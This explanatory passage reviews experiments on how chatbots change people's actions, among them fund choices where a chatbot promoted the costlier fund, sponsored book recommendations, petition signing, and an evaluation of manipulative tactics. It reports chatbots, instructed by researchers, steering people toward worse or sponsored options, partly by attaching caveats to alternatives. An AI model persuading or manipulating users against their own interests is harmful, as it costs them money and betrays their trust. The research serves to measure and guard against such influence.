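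Unlike the donation experiments, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a choice with a right answer. Investors picked one of two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For the amount each person had decided to invest, one fund paid more whatever the index did. A random draw decided which fund the adviser would promote. Human advisers earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose that fund. Investors knew that their choice affected the bonus, but not which fund would earn it. In one version of the chatbot treatment, the chatbot supposedly belonged to a bank with a similar interest.

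| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, from a bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Layperson | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 points when instructed to promote the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when instructed to promote the worse one. The bank's chatbot outdid the lay advisers by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. The two chatbots combined outdid the professionals by only 6.4 and 3.6 points, respectively, and with 200 investors in the professional group, both leads could be due to chance.

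People's ability to choose well on their own only partly protected them from a chatbot's bad advice. Among those who had invested larger amounts, 88% picked the better fund without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

The third experiment is closer to everyday shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. Of the people using a search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those a chatbot tried to persuade. Telling people about the sponsorship and labeling the books lowered the chatbot's rate to 55.5%. The 61.2% and 55.5% figures come from experiments run a few weeks apart, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 12 points.

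### Why behavior changed in some experiments and not in others

The adviser's instructions probably explain most of the contrast. The shopping experiment provides the clearest evidence, because one group used the same chat interface with a chatbot that also listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Only 26.8% of that group chose a sponsored book, so telling the chatbot to persuade people added about 34 percentage points. One of its tactics was to attach caveats to the other books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when it attached more of these caveats, though the researchers didn't assign them at random.

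The effect on people's actions may also depend on what the chatbot is told to do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, told chatbots to get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the first of two experiments, signing rose by 12.8 percentage points, but the share of a bonus that people donated to the organization behind the petition rose by only 4.9 points. That is much less than the 21.3 points for the chatbot told to raise donations, although the charities, chatbots and bonuses also differed.

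The contrast between values and facts explains less than one might expect. Giving to Save the Children is as much a question of values as giving to a malaria charity, yet a chatbot with a goal changed it by 21 points. An effect that large would have been about £20 in the lottery experiment and easy to detect. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no significant difference between objective and subjective decisions in how much the chatbot brought people's decisions closer together.

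The effect of the stakes is harder to judge. The £97 prize was large, but people's decisions counted only if they won. In the fund experiment, the fees and average returns imply that picking the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, so investors had little reason to check an adviser's arithmetic. The petition researchers varied the bonus from 50 pence to £4. With the two largest bonuses, the chatbots raised donations by 12 pence, or about 4% of the money. That is close to the overall effect, so the effect didn't vanish as the bonus grew, but £4 is still far less than a bad pension plan would cost.

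People made all of these choices in the same session as the conversation. An immediate effect is enough for a persuader who needs a signature or a purchase on the spot, but the second donation decision gives little reason to expect such effects to last.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Most of the persuasion research measures opinions, but in the petition experiments, the approaches that raised support for the petition most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of chatbot and instructions, and across them the correlation between increased support and signatures was 0.05. The second compared eight strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. These results cast doubt on the assumption, which forecasters often make, that whatever changes opinions most will also change behavior most.

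With only 15 and eight data points, these correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Their intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so there could still be a moderate link. The comparison of strategies is more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for asking people to plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the chatbot combine strategies.

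The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the rise in signatures came mainly from people who had. Hackenburg and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, but it makes sense, since someone who already agrees may need only encouragement to sign.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both beliefs and actions in 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro, instructed to promote one option, with one-sided information cards, and the results varied by topic.

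- On public policy, the chatbot changed beliefs and got more people to sign a petition than the cards did, but it didn't clearly raise donations.
- On investments, it changed beliefs and made people more willing to stake bonus money on their strategy, but not clearly more likely to ask for a financial adviser.
- On health, it got more people to switch their preferred food supplement when it had instructions to use manipulative tactics, but didn't clearly change whether they would give up bonus money for a trial or consult a health adviser.

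The health result is a reason for caution about vaccine chatbots, though an unfamiliar supplement is a poor stand-in for a shingles vaccine. The chatbot was also compared with cards that argued for the same option, so its effect could be larger when compared with no information.

### Reading a study with only one kind of outcome

A study that reports only trust offers little basis for predicting what people will do. In the lottery experiment, trust differed by d = 0.9, but there was no clear difference in donations. In the fund experiment, investors rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, so they were still fairly satisfied with advice that would have cost them money. Trust may be a better predictor of whether people come back, but testing that would require data on return visits.

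When a study measures opinions, it helps to ask how many people already agreed and what stops them from acting. Suppose 50 of 100 residents intend to get the shingles vaccine, and half of them do. A chatbot that persuades ten more residents would produce five more vaccinations if they follow through at the same rate. A chatbot that persuades nobody but helps residents book, so that 60% of the original 50 follow through, would also produce five more. Only the first chatbot's effect would show up in a survey of opinions.

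Reports of past behavior come closer to measuring action, but they need a comparison group. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of a control group that had talked about hobbies. The 16-point gap is more informative than the 75.6%, but it compares different kinds of advice. Some people may also have remembered following advice that they had only meant to follow, or counted something they would have done anyway.

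A real choice is better evidence of influence, but its strength depends on what people give up by making it. In the shopping experiment, people could keep the book they had picked or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. If people kept sponsored books about as often as other books, roughly 21 in 100 would have ended up with one after the chatbot's persuasion, compared with 8 in 100 after a search. The chatbot's advantage would still be large, but estimating sales from the 61.2% alone would greatly overstate them. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship and the attempt at persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

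The health department should therefore count vaccinations some months later, as well as ask residents what they think of its shingles chatbot. It could randomly offer some residents the chatbot and others the usual leaflet, then compare vaccination records for everyone in both groups. Suppose 20% of residents offered the leaflet would get the vaccine, and an increase to 25% would justify the cost of the chatbot. The department would then need about 1,100 residents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.
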